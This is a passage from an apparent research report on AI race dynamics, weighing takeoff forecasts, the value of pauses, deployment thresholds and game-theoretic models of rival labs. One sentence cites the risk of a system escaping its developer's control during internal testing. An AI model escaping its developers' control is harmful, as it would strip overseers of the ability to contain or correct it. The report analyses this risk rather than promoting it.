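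The AI Futures Project values late months of takeoff more than early ones, partly because more capable AI could help with alignment and governance. In Gan's baseline, early months are worth more because knowledge gained early protects every later system. A month's pause at the start of takeoff cuts cumulative hazard by about 12 percent. Later pauses help less, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the hazard, because by then the current system is dangerous and little of the total danger is still ahead.

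Gan tests how much better late safety research would have to be for a later pause to work best. In the baseline, a one-year pause that shifts computing power from capabilities to safety works best at the start of takeoff, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. The start remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. If half of what researchers know also becomes outdated during takeoff, the best time moves to month 9.2, but pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. Late months could be worth more if the danger continues after takeoff, a possibility Gan's baseline excludes.

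### Objections to discounting early acceleration

One defence of early acceleration is that it makes later progress slower than it would otherwise be, which recovers some of the lost time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that avoiding RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers) would slow progress at first, but lead to faster and more abrupt change once people realised what AI could do. If so, a lab that makes today's AI look six months more advanced might bring takeoff forward by only three months, and takeoff might be less sudden.

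*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, replies that even slightly faster progress now can bring catastrophe significantly closer, because early progress is exponential. Conjecture also objects that the accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, and sees no clear line between revealing what existing systems can do and discovering new capabilities. This last point seems especially relevant to a new lab, which has to do both to compete.

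Much of the harm may come through investment. A commenter on the forum essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimates that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research spending would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. On this view, an early product can do lasting damage even if the model behind it is harmless, because rivals build data centres and hire researchers sooner, and keep both.

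A commenter in the same discussion accepts that ChatGPT may have added $10 billion in AI investment, but compares this with a total of $200 to $500 billion. That increase of 2 to 5 percent might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The commenter adds that ChatGPT probably sped up progress in other ways too. If takeoff were two weeks shorter, an entrant with a 25 percent chance of winning would need a margin of about 4 points in the high-risk case. It would need only about half a point if the two weeks were lost before takeoff, when labs learned a tenth as fast.

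Governments and the public also need time, and could have used the early months even if alignment researchers could not. Amodei agrees that society needs time for public deliberation. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow down, but could do so more effectively and with fewer drawbacks if it prepared. A cap on each company's risk would take especially long to prepare because it depends on competent outside assessors.

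In the AI Futures Project's example, such a cap lowers the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Suppose each month lost before takeoff makes the cap 2 percentage points less likely to be ready in time. Each lost month then raises the risk by 0.7 points, and an entrant with a 25 percent chance of winning needs a margin of almost 3 points to offset it. The 2-point figure is only illustrative, but the example shows that early months can be valuable even if researchers learn nothing from early models.

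Slowing down while capabilities are low also leaves rivals with less to steal. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to spend more time at that stage if companies cannot protect their models from theft or from distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. An entrant with poor security could therefore do harm well before its own models became dangerous.

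### Current forecasts

The acceleration an entrant causes is more likely to fall in the valuable months if takeoff is near. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for the Automated Coder, the milestone that starts the takeoff period. It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

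The group's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months and puts the milestone around May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as adjusted survey results from Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is late 2027. Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete give similar dates.

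Kokotajlo also compares events with AI 2027, a scenario the group published in 2025. The milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, is less certain and gives a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

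The forecasts have moved a lot within a year. When discussing its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project gave dates from about 2029 to 2031. By its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date, but for a more demanding milestone than automating programming. Its median for AI doing over 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. The August update depends on it less because it adds the other two methods.

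The length of takeoff is at least as uncertain. According to Gan, the medians in the AI Futures Model's October 2026 forecasts ranged from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The August update lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs by including the time labs need to train new models before they benefit from better software. Eli Lifland, a third forecaster in the group, expects a shorter takeoff than the model does because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips. Halstead thinks including such AI would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

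These disagreements may last until takeoff. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the August forecast, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreeing, even though Kokotajlo's median for the end of takeoff was less than two and a half years away. A forecaster commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but the end of takeoff later, which implies a longer takeoff.

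The next table gives the break-even margin across this range for an entrant that shortens takeoff by one month and has a 25 percent chance of winning. The figures are this report's own calculations from Gan's values at full speed. The 9- and 36-month figures in the last column assume that the value of a month falls with the starting risk as it does in the 18-month case.

| Takeoff at full speed | Margin if the starting risk is 75% | Margin if the starting risk is 25% |
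|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 points | 3 points |
| 18 months | 8 points | 5 points |
| 36 months | 10 points | 6 points |

Varying the length of takeoff across the range of median forecasts, 9 to 18 months, changes the required margin by less than a factor of two. The entrant's chance of winning can matter more. If that chance is 10 percent instead of 25, every figure in the table is two and a half times as large, so the 8-point margin becomes 21 points.

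Timelines affect the margin mainly through the months before takeoff. In the simple patent race described earlier, the break-even margin equals the value of a lost month multiplied by the expected wait without the entrant. If labs learn a tenth as fast before takeoff as during it, a month before takeoff is worth 0.3 points. The margin is then about 5 points if takeoff would otherwise start in mid-2028, 18 months from now. If it would start in late 2032, the margin is about 21 points, because an entrant has more time to bring takeoff forward. Months that far from takeoff may be worth much less than 0.3 points, though, since researchers would have weaker models to work with. With long timelines, the case for entry therefore depends heavily on how much people would achieve with the extra years.

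## When a careful developer should stop waiting

A careful developer at the frontier partly chooses its own safety margin. Once it can build the system that determines the outcome, it can deploy immediately or wait while its researchers make the system safer. Waiting widens the margin, but a less careful rival may deploy first.

### Waiting under a background threat

Binder (2021) built a very simple model of this choice, which Bostrom (2026) cites as earlier work in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, the developer has no rivals, and humanity faces a constant threat of extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would end that threat for good, and an unsafe one would kill everybody. The developer wants only to maximise the chance of a safe superintelligence.

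Let p be the chance that the system would be safe if deployed now, p′ the rate at which that chance is rising, and b the background rate of extinction per year. Waiting for a short time Δ raises p by p′Δ. But there is a chance of bΔ that humanity does not survive the wait, which costs bΔ × p. The developer should therefore wait as long as

p′/p > b

In words, it should wait while the proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the background rate of extinction.

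Now suppose the system's risk, q = 1 − p, falls at a steady rate d. Then p′ is dq, and the developer should deploy once its risk has fallen to

q = b/(b + d)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a careful developer should stop waiting once it reaches about 1 percent when the background rate is 0.1 percent a year, or about 9 percent when the background rate is 1 percent a year.

If safety research stops making progress, d is zero and the formula gives 100 percent, so the developer should deploy however dangerous its system is. This follows from assuming that the background threat never goes away, which makes extinction certain eventually. If people could reduce the other threats without superintelligence, they would have much more reason to wait.

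### Self-interest and shared safety techniques

Most developers also care about their own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own b at 1 percent a year even if humanity's is 0.1 percent. It would then deploy at a 9 percent risk, although it would be best for humanity if it waited until the risk fell to 1 percent. A company that had a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt each year, and saw bankruptcy as no better than extinction, would deploy at a 50 percent risk.

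Binder points out that spreading safety techniques could therefore backfire. A technique might make a system safe enough for a selfish developer to deploy but not safe enough for humanity to want it deployed.

The danger is real, but only if something else would have stopped the selfish developer. Suppose a selfish government faces a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, and a newly published technique would cut it to 5 percent. With the technique, the government deploys at once and the overall risk is 5 percent. Without it, the government waits about eight years and deploys at 9 percent. Now suppose a more patient authority might have taken control during those eight years and would have waited until the risk was 1 percent. The overall risk under its control would have been about 4 percent, including the background threat. Publishing then does harm only if that authority had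 more than about an 80 percent chance of taking control.

A weaker technique is more likely to backfire. If it cuts the risk only to 8.5 percent, the selfish government still deploys at once. Without the technique, that government would have waited, at an overall risk of about 9.4 percent including the background threat, so publishing does harm if the authority had more than about a 16 percent chance. A careful lab would do best to share methods that make rivals much safer, and to be wary of those that make them just confident enough to deploy.

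### When the threat comes from rivals

For an AI lab, the main drawback of waiting is that someone else may deploy first. This reference extends Binder's model by replacing the background threat with rivals. They deploy at a total rate of L per year, and their system causes a catastrophe with probability R. The careful developer's risk is q and falls at rate d.

Waiting for a short time Δ lowers the developer's own risk by dqΔ. There is also a chance of LΔ that a rival deploys during the wait, which replaces a risk of q with a risk of R. The developer should wait if dq > L(R − q), and deploy once its risk reaches

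q = LR/(L + d)

Suppose R is 40 percent, each rival has a rate of 0.25 a year, and d is 0.5 a year, which means the developer's risk falls by about 39 percent a year. The table is for a developer that starts no safer than its rivals.

| Rivals | Deploys once its risk reaches | Safety margin | Length of wait | Chance of deploying first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 27 points | 26 months | 58% | 25% |
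| 2 | 20% | 20 points | 17 months | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 27% | 13 points | 10 months | 44% | 34% |

With four rivals instead of one, the developer can keep only half the margin and is less likely to deploy first, so its presence lowers the overall risk by 6 points instead of 15. If each month of acceleration adds 2 points, its margin can offset about eight months of acceleration with one rival but only three with four. Any other waiting time would lower the risk by less.

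The rivals' risk stays fixed in this example. If it instead falls at the same rate d as the developer's, the decision depends on the ratio between the two risks. The developer should deploy at once if its risk is less than L/(L + d) times its rivals', and otherwise keep waiting. That fraction is a third with one rival and two thirds with four. A developer half as dangerous as its rivals should therefore keep waiting if it has one rival, even if that rival might deploy first, but deploy at once if it has four.

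A developer that also wants to win for its own sake will stop waiting sooner. If e is the enmity term from the 2013 race model, the threshold becomes L(R + e(1 − R))/(L + d). At an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 13 to 23 percent with one rival and from 27 to 47 percent with four. With four rivals, a developer that began as the most cautious would deploy at a higher risk than its rivals' 40 percent.

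As L grows, the threshold approaches R, and the developer should deploy as soon as it is even slightly safer than its rivals. Tan assumes this extreme case, in which the rival deploys if the developer does not. Let V be the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, S the loser's share, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth SπV − (1 − π)D. The term with D is the same in both, so it cancels, and each side deploys once V reaches

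I/((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe does not affect when a careful developer should stop waiting. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the less willing the country is to strike first.

The saviour premium described earlier brings D, the loss from a catastrophe, back into the calculation, but only as a reason to deploy sooner. With no share for the loser, a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance of safety, a developer that thinks itself no safer than its rival deploys once the AI is worth 12.5 to it. If D is 100 and the developer thinks its rival is 5 percentage points less safe, that threshold falls to 6.25. If it thinks the gap is 10 points, it deploys even if the AI is worth nothing to it.

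In the extension, by contrast, a developer can gain by waiting because its rivals may not be ready. A lab that expects its rivals to deploy sooner than they will gives up safety without any benefit. If a lab had one rival but believed it had four, it would deploy after 10 months instead of 26, and the overall risk would be about 29 percent instead of 25.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

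So far, we have considered only whether a delay changes the chance of a catastrophe. Bostrom also counts the people who die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a safe superintelligence might cure. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asks what timing would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations.

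It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if it also made life twice as good.

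These limits fall sharply when waiting can make AI safer. Let b now be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and b₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk falls to

q = (b − b₁)/(b + d)

This threshold is almost the same as Binder's rule, but with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. It allows much more risk because people die far more often than species go extinct. The next table combines it with Bostrom's results for how long to wait.

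| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years instead of 31, which a commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found to be a typo.)

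Bostrom then varies what people value. If they value each year 3 percent less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for less. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 1 percent a year, they should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight also favours an earlier launch.

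### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, it falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and much more slowly after that.

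If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause between having AGI and launching it is 1.3 years. If the decision-maker can also choose when AGI arrives, it should skip the five years before AGI and still pause for 1.3 years. By the scenario's rates, the launch would come five years sooner but carry a 26 percent risk instead of 20 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent, being able to choose when AGI arrives no longer makes the launch earlier. Bostrom sums up the usual result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

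Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the five-year scenario, if nobody knows how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because some systems pass early, but the average risk rises slightly. Bostrom argues that a developer needs a rule for responding to evidence more than a launch date.

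A careful lab could follow the first half of this advice and then be unable to follow the second. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads last only a few months. Combining the paper's rates of safety progress with the rival extension gives a rough estimate of how long a lab should pause. If every lab starts at 40 percent risk and rivals stay there, a lab with one rival should pause for 1.3 years, which lowers its risk to 21 percent. With four rivals, it should pause for less than four months, which lowers its risk to 28 percent. If the lab's hurry to reach AGI also helps rivals catch up, it may lose the lead it hoped to use for the pause.

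The advice also depends on when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model, all the AI risk comes at launch, and none comes from the systems developers build on the way to AGI. In the takeoff model from the previous sections, those earlier systems are dangerous too, and an early pause usually helps more than a late one. Gan notes that a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of a safety limit. If a system could escape its developer's control during internal testing, withholding it from customers would not remove that danger.

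### What earlier arrival is worth

The break-even formula has so far counted only the harm from acceleration, but it can also include the benefit Bostrom describes. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 40 percent. In Bostrom's first model, about 0.21 percent of people die during a month of delay, and launching on time would have prevented 60 percent of these deaths. Waiting also guarantees a month of ordinary life, which offsets a little of this benefit. Bringing AI forward by a month is therefore worth as much as lowering the catastrophe probability by 0.12 percentage points.

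Call this benefit k. The break-even margin becomes

m = a(v − k)/w

where a is the acceleration in months, v the risk added by each lost month and w the win probability. In the original example, with three months of acceleration, 2 points of added risk a month and a 25 percent chance of winning, the required margin falls only from 24 points to 22.6. If a lost month added just 0.1 points of risk, however, v − k would be negative. Acceleration would then be a benefit, and the entrant would need no safety margin at all.

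The figure of 0.12 is probably too high for a short delay. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual rate is less than 1 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year). Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a few months of delay would not take away their chance of a longer life. With the actual death rate, k is about 0.03 points. But k could be as high as 0.28 if life after superintelligence would be immensely better and people discounted the future at 3 percent a year. Even that is far below the 2 points that a month of takeoff may be worth.

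Counting present lives also makes little difference to when a lab in a close race should deploy, because the fear of being overtaken already gives it a much stronger reason to hurry. Including deaths at Bostrom's rate in the rival extension raises the threshold from 13 to 16 percent with one rival, and from 27 to 28 percent with four.

### Replies that count future generations

The strongest disagreement is about whose interests count. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores the interests of future generations. In 2013, Bostrom gave those interests so much weight that he valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that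 nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made related objections. Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that continues after them. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper explores one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that the 97 percent limit does not mean such a risk is acceptable. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

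One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about themselves should wait 8 months and can expect to live 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they should wait 11 years. They can then expect to live 1,008 years, and by Bostrom's formulas the risk at launch is 6 percent instead of 19 percent. In every case the commenter examined, being willing to give up a tenth of life expectancy delayed the launch by at least four years.

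The same commenter used illustrative percentages to compare a 50-50 gamble on everyone's life with a plan that certainly kills half of all people and gives the rest very long lives. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, but the plan is sure to leave survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse. The commenter argued that since most people would find the plan appalling, they should not accept the gamble either.

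The thresholds below assume that the risk falls by 10 percent a year and that there are no rivals.

| What the developer tries to protect | Risk at which it should deploy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's long-term survival, with a 0.1% yearly background threat | 1% |
| People now alive, giving up a tenth of life expectancy for later generations (starting from 20%) | 6% |
| Its own survival, with a 1% yearly threat | 9% |
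| The life expectancy of people now alive | 19% |

Some replies accept Bostrom's focus on people now alive but raise possibilities that make hurrying less attractive. Several commenters wanted the paper to consider cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or life extension without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. In the five-year scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI exists. Other commenters doubted that everyone would receive the longer lives, or worried that people who controlled the AI could inflict fates worse than death on everyone else.

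Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that reducing existential risk is worth less if the risk will remain high afterwards, which weakens the case for waiting on behalf of future generations. If humanity faced a 20 percent chance of extinction every century even after surviving AI, it could expect to last only about five more centuries. Preventing an AI catastrophe would still matter a great deal, but not astronomically. But Binder and Bostrom both expect a safe superintelligence to reduce other dangers, in which case the future could be very long.

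These moral views disagree about whether to enter the race only when a lost month adds very little risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent and the background threat is 0.1 percent, somebody concerned only with humanity's survival would accept up to 0.005 percentage points of added risk for AI to arrive a month earlier. By Bostrom's first model, somebody concerned only with living people would accept up to 0.12 points. Both should consider acceleration harmful if each lost month adds 2 points, as it might during takeoff. They would disagree about a lab that sped up the field years before takeoff, if researchers could have learned only a little in the months it removed.

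## How much risk makes rivals prefer to slow down together

Some heads of rival AI labs have suggested that they would rather pause together than race. This casts doubt on a founder's claim that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, which assumes that rivals will race whatever one lab does. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

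If they meant it, a careful entrant has more to consider than its chance of winning, because it might break a pause that would otherwise have held, or it might be the lab willing to pause first.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. There, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. This game has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back, and both players prefer the second.

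The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out how much risk turns one game into the other. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. Whoever builds it first causes a catastrophe with probability p, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the side that built it first gains W and the other loses W. If both build it, each is equally likely to be first.

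Suppose the rival pauses. A side that builds alone gets (1 − p)W − pD, and a side that also pauses gets 0. Pausing is better if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

p > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only if winning is about as good as a catastrophe is bad.

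The table gives one side's payoffs when W is 1 and D is 9.

| What the two sides do | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5 percent risk, each lab does better by building whatever its rival does, so the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, they face a stag hunt, in which each lab does better by slowing down if its rival also slows down, but by building if its rival builds.

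The threshold comes from comparing building with pausing when the rival pauses. A side can lose, or be in a two-sided race at all, only if its rival builds, so neither fear of losing nor the odds of winning such a race affects the threshold.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already argued that a race between countries is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar threshold when a pause is impossible. In its game, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, although both countries may still accelerate.

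One commenter objected that winning could be worth far more than the post assumes. A ruler who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a way to live almost forever. If W is as large as D for the people who decide, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

### How much trust a pause needs

Above the threshold, a pause is possible, but each side must still believe the other will keep to it. At a 20 percent risk, a side that pauses gains 1.0 if its rival also pauses and loses 0.8 if the rival builds, so it should pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that the rival will (0.8 divided by 1.8). At a 12 percent risk, just above the threshold, it must be at least 81 percent sure.

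If losing to a rival were as bad as a catastrophe, the confidence required at a 20 percent risk would rise from 44 to 80 percent. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, doubts that any treaty could be stable because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it. His objection is about whether rivals would have this confidence, so a low threshold does not answer it.

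A third lab makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, even if it is no riskier than the other two. Suppose all three labs have a 20 percent risk, each loser still loses W, and the labs decide independently. By this reference's calculation, each lab must then be 65 percent sure that each rival will slow down, up from 44 percent with two labs.

A careful entrant may even break the pause because it is careful, since the p in the threshold is the risk from a developer's own AI. Suppose two incumbents each have a 20 percent risk, an entrant has an 8 percent risk, and the threshold is 10 percent. The incumbents would pause if everyone else did, but the entrant gains by building alone. Once it builds, the incumbents do better by joining in, and if all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 16 percent. Without the entrant, the risk would have been 20 percent if the incumbents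 raced and zero if they paused. Entry therefore increases the risk if the incumbents would otherwise have had more than a 20 percent chance of pausing, even before counting any acceleration.

An entrant with a 12 percent risk would have kept to the pause. An entrant with an 8 percent risk would also have kept to it if it thought a catastrophe was 99 times as bad as winning is good, since its threshold would then be 1 percent. A lab that is good at safety but eager to win is the most likely to break a pause.

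All this assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from doing harm. In a comment, the post's author adds that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. If each AI is equally dangerous and the risks are independent, a side should pause once p exceeds W/D (11 percent in the example), even if its rival keeps building, so a lab could pause first without having to trust its rival.

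### Tan's race to deploy first

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a similar danger. As described earlier, the catastrophe does not affect each developer's decision, because the developer would suffer just as much from a rival's disaster as from its own.

Suppose the AI is worth 25 to whoever deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A catastrophe costs each side 100, and the loser gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is worth

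0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10

Coming second is worth −20, because the loser faces the same 20 percent chance of losing 100 and has no chance of the prize. Each developer would rather lose 10 than 20, so it deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, deploying first would be worth −30 and coming second −40, so deploying first would still be better by 10.

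Developers race to deploy once the AI is worth more than 12.5, but the winner can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. The suicide region lies between these values, where developers deploy at an expected loss. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Yet these are also the payoffs of a stag hunt. If both developers wait, each gets 0, which is better than the −10 from deploying alone. Tan's suicide region is exactly the range in which each side would wait if it trusted the other to wait. If a simultaneous rush gives each side an even chance of being first, a developer should wait when it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will wait. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe widens the suicide region, but it also lowers that threshold to one in seven, which makes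 a pause easier to sustain.

The models disagree because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. Developers who assume that their rival will deploy rule out the possibility that both wait, which is the only outcome in which the size of the catastrophe matters.

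A careful developer needs more trust in its rival than an ordinary one does before it will pause. If it thinks the rival's AI is only 70 percent likely to be safe, coming second is worth −30 instead of −20, so it must see at least a one-half chance that the rival will wait, instead of one-third. The developer can believe in its own safety and still pause, but that belief makes it quicker to abandon the pause.

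Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only make developers think a catastrophe would be more harmful. But it would probably also make them think a catastrophe is more likely. In Tan's formula, lowering the chance of safety from 80 to 50 percent raises the value at which developers deploy from 12.5 to 20. In a stag hunt, a higher estimate of either the harm or the probability makes a pause easier to keep.

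### Making the first mover pay

Tan's remedy is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys. Since the loser does not pay it, it does not cancel out. If the first mover must pay Q when its AI proves unsafe, and the loser gets no share of the prize, it deploys once the AI is worth

(I + (1 − π)Q)/π

where I is the cost of deployment and π the chance that the AI is safe. A liability of 50 raises the threshold in the example from 12.5 to 25. A liability of 200, twice what each side would lose in a catastrophe, raises it to 62.5. That is the value at which a planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy.

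Nobody could collect such a debt after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that no developer could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for severe but survivable disasters.

The required deposit may be smaller than Tan suggests, because the formula assumes the developer pays only if its AI is unsafe, whereas under the proposal it loses the deposit whenever the AI lacks a certificate. A guaranteed loss of 40 deters an uncertified deployment as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. But it would then have to be hard to get a certificate for an unsafe system, and a developer that expected total dominance might still be willing to lose the deposit.

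Such a rule would probably be more useful to a careful entrant than a promise to wait, because it would make deployment less attractive to every developer, including those that do not trust the entrant.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In the two models so far, the only choice is whether to build. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and they face a hazard only when the leader is above a rising safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of alignment research and institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and the firms' maximum speed of 1.

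Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α per unit of capability, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and both firms start on the threshold. If they race together instead of pacing at speed g, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they face the hazard. Racing together is therefore better for both if the hazard is below

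(1 − g)(α − β)

and no stable agreement to pace can exist, since either firm could guarantee itself at least the racing payoff.

Now suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival advances either way. But it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile, even against that rival, if the hazard is above

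(1 − g)α

Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above the higher value, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing no longer is.

For example, let α be 40 percent and β 20 percent, with time measured in years. The table shows how the regions depend on the speed of safety progress.

| Safety speed as a share of maximum AI speed | Only racing is stable | Either is stable | Only pacing is stable |
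|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hazard below 16% a year | 16% to 32% | Above 32% |
| 50% | Below 10% | 10% to 20% | Above 20% |
| 80% | Below 4% | 4% to 8% | Above 8% |

Faster safety progress makes slowing down together more attractive because firms give up less growth by staying behind the threshold. An entrant that published useful safety research could therefore make a pause possible among its rivals without winning anything. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises gradually above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI, because racing firms then get ahead of the threshold only slowly.

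Patient firms are also more inclined to pace when the hazard rises as the race progresses, because they give more weight to the dangerous later part. Investors who demand quick returns make pacing less attractive, so a new lab that depends on them may find it harder to pace than an established one.

The hazard in the AI Futures Project's takeoff example averages about 92 percent a year, far above every value in the table. Labs might still race, because a year of full-speed progress during takeoff might also be worth far more. With safety at half speed, unconditional racing could still be an equilibrium if a lab's profits would grow more than sixfold a year while its rival stood still.

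### When the frontier is already too far ahead

Pausing does not always save firms that are already above the threshold, because the hazard continues until safety catches up. The middle row of the table has a hazard of 15 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent a year. At those rates, the paper's formulas imply that two firms that are level in the race prefer to wait if safety will catch up within about 15 months, and to race otherwise.

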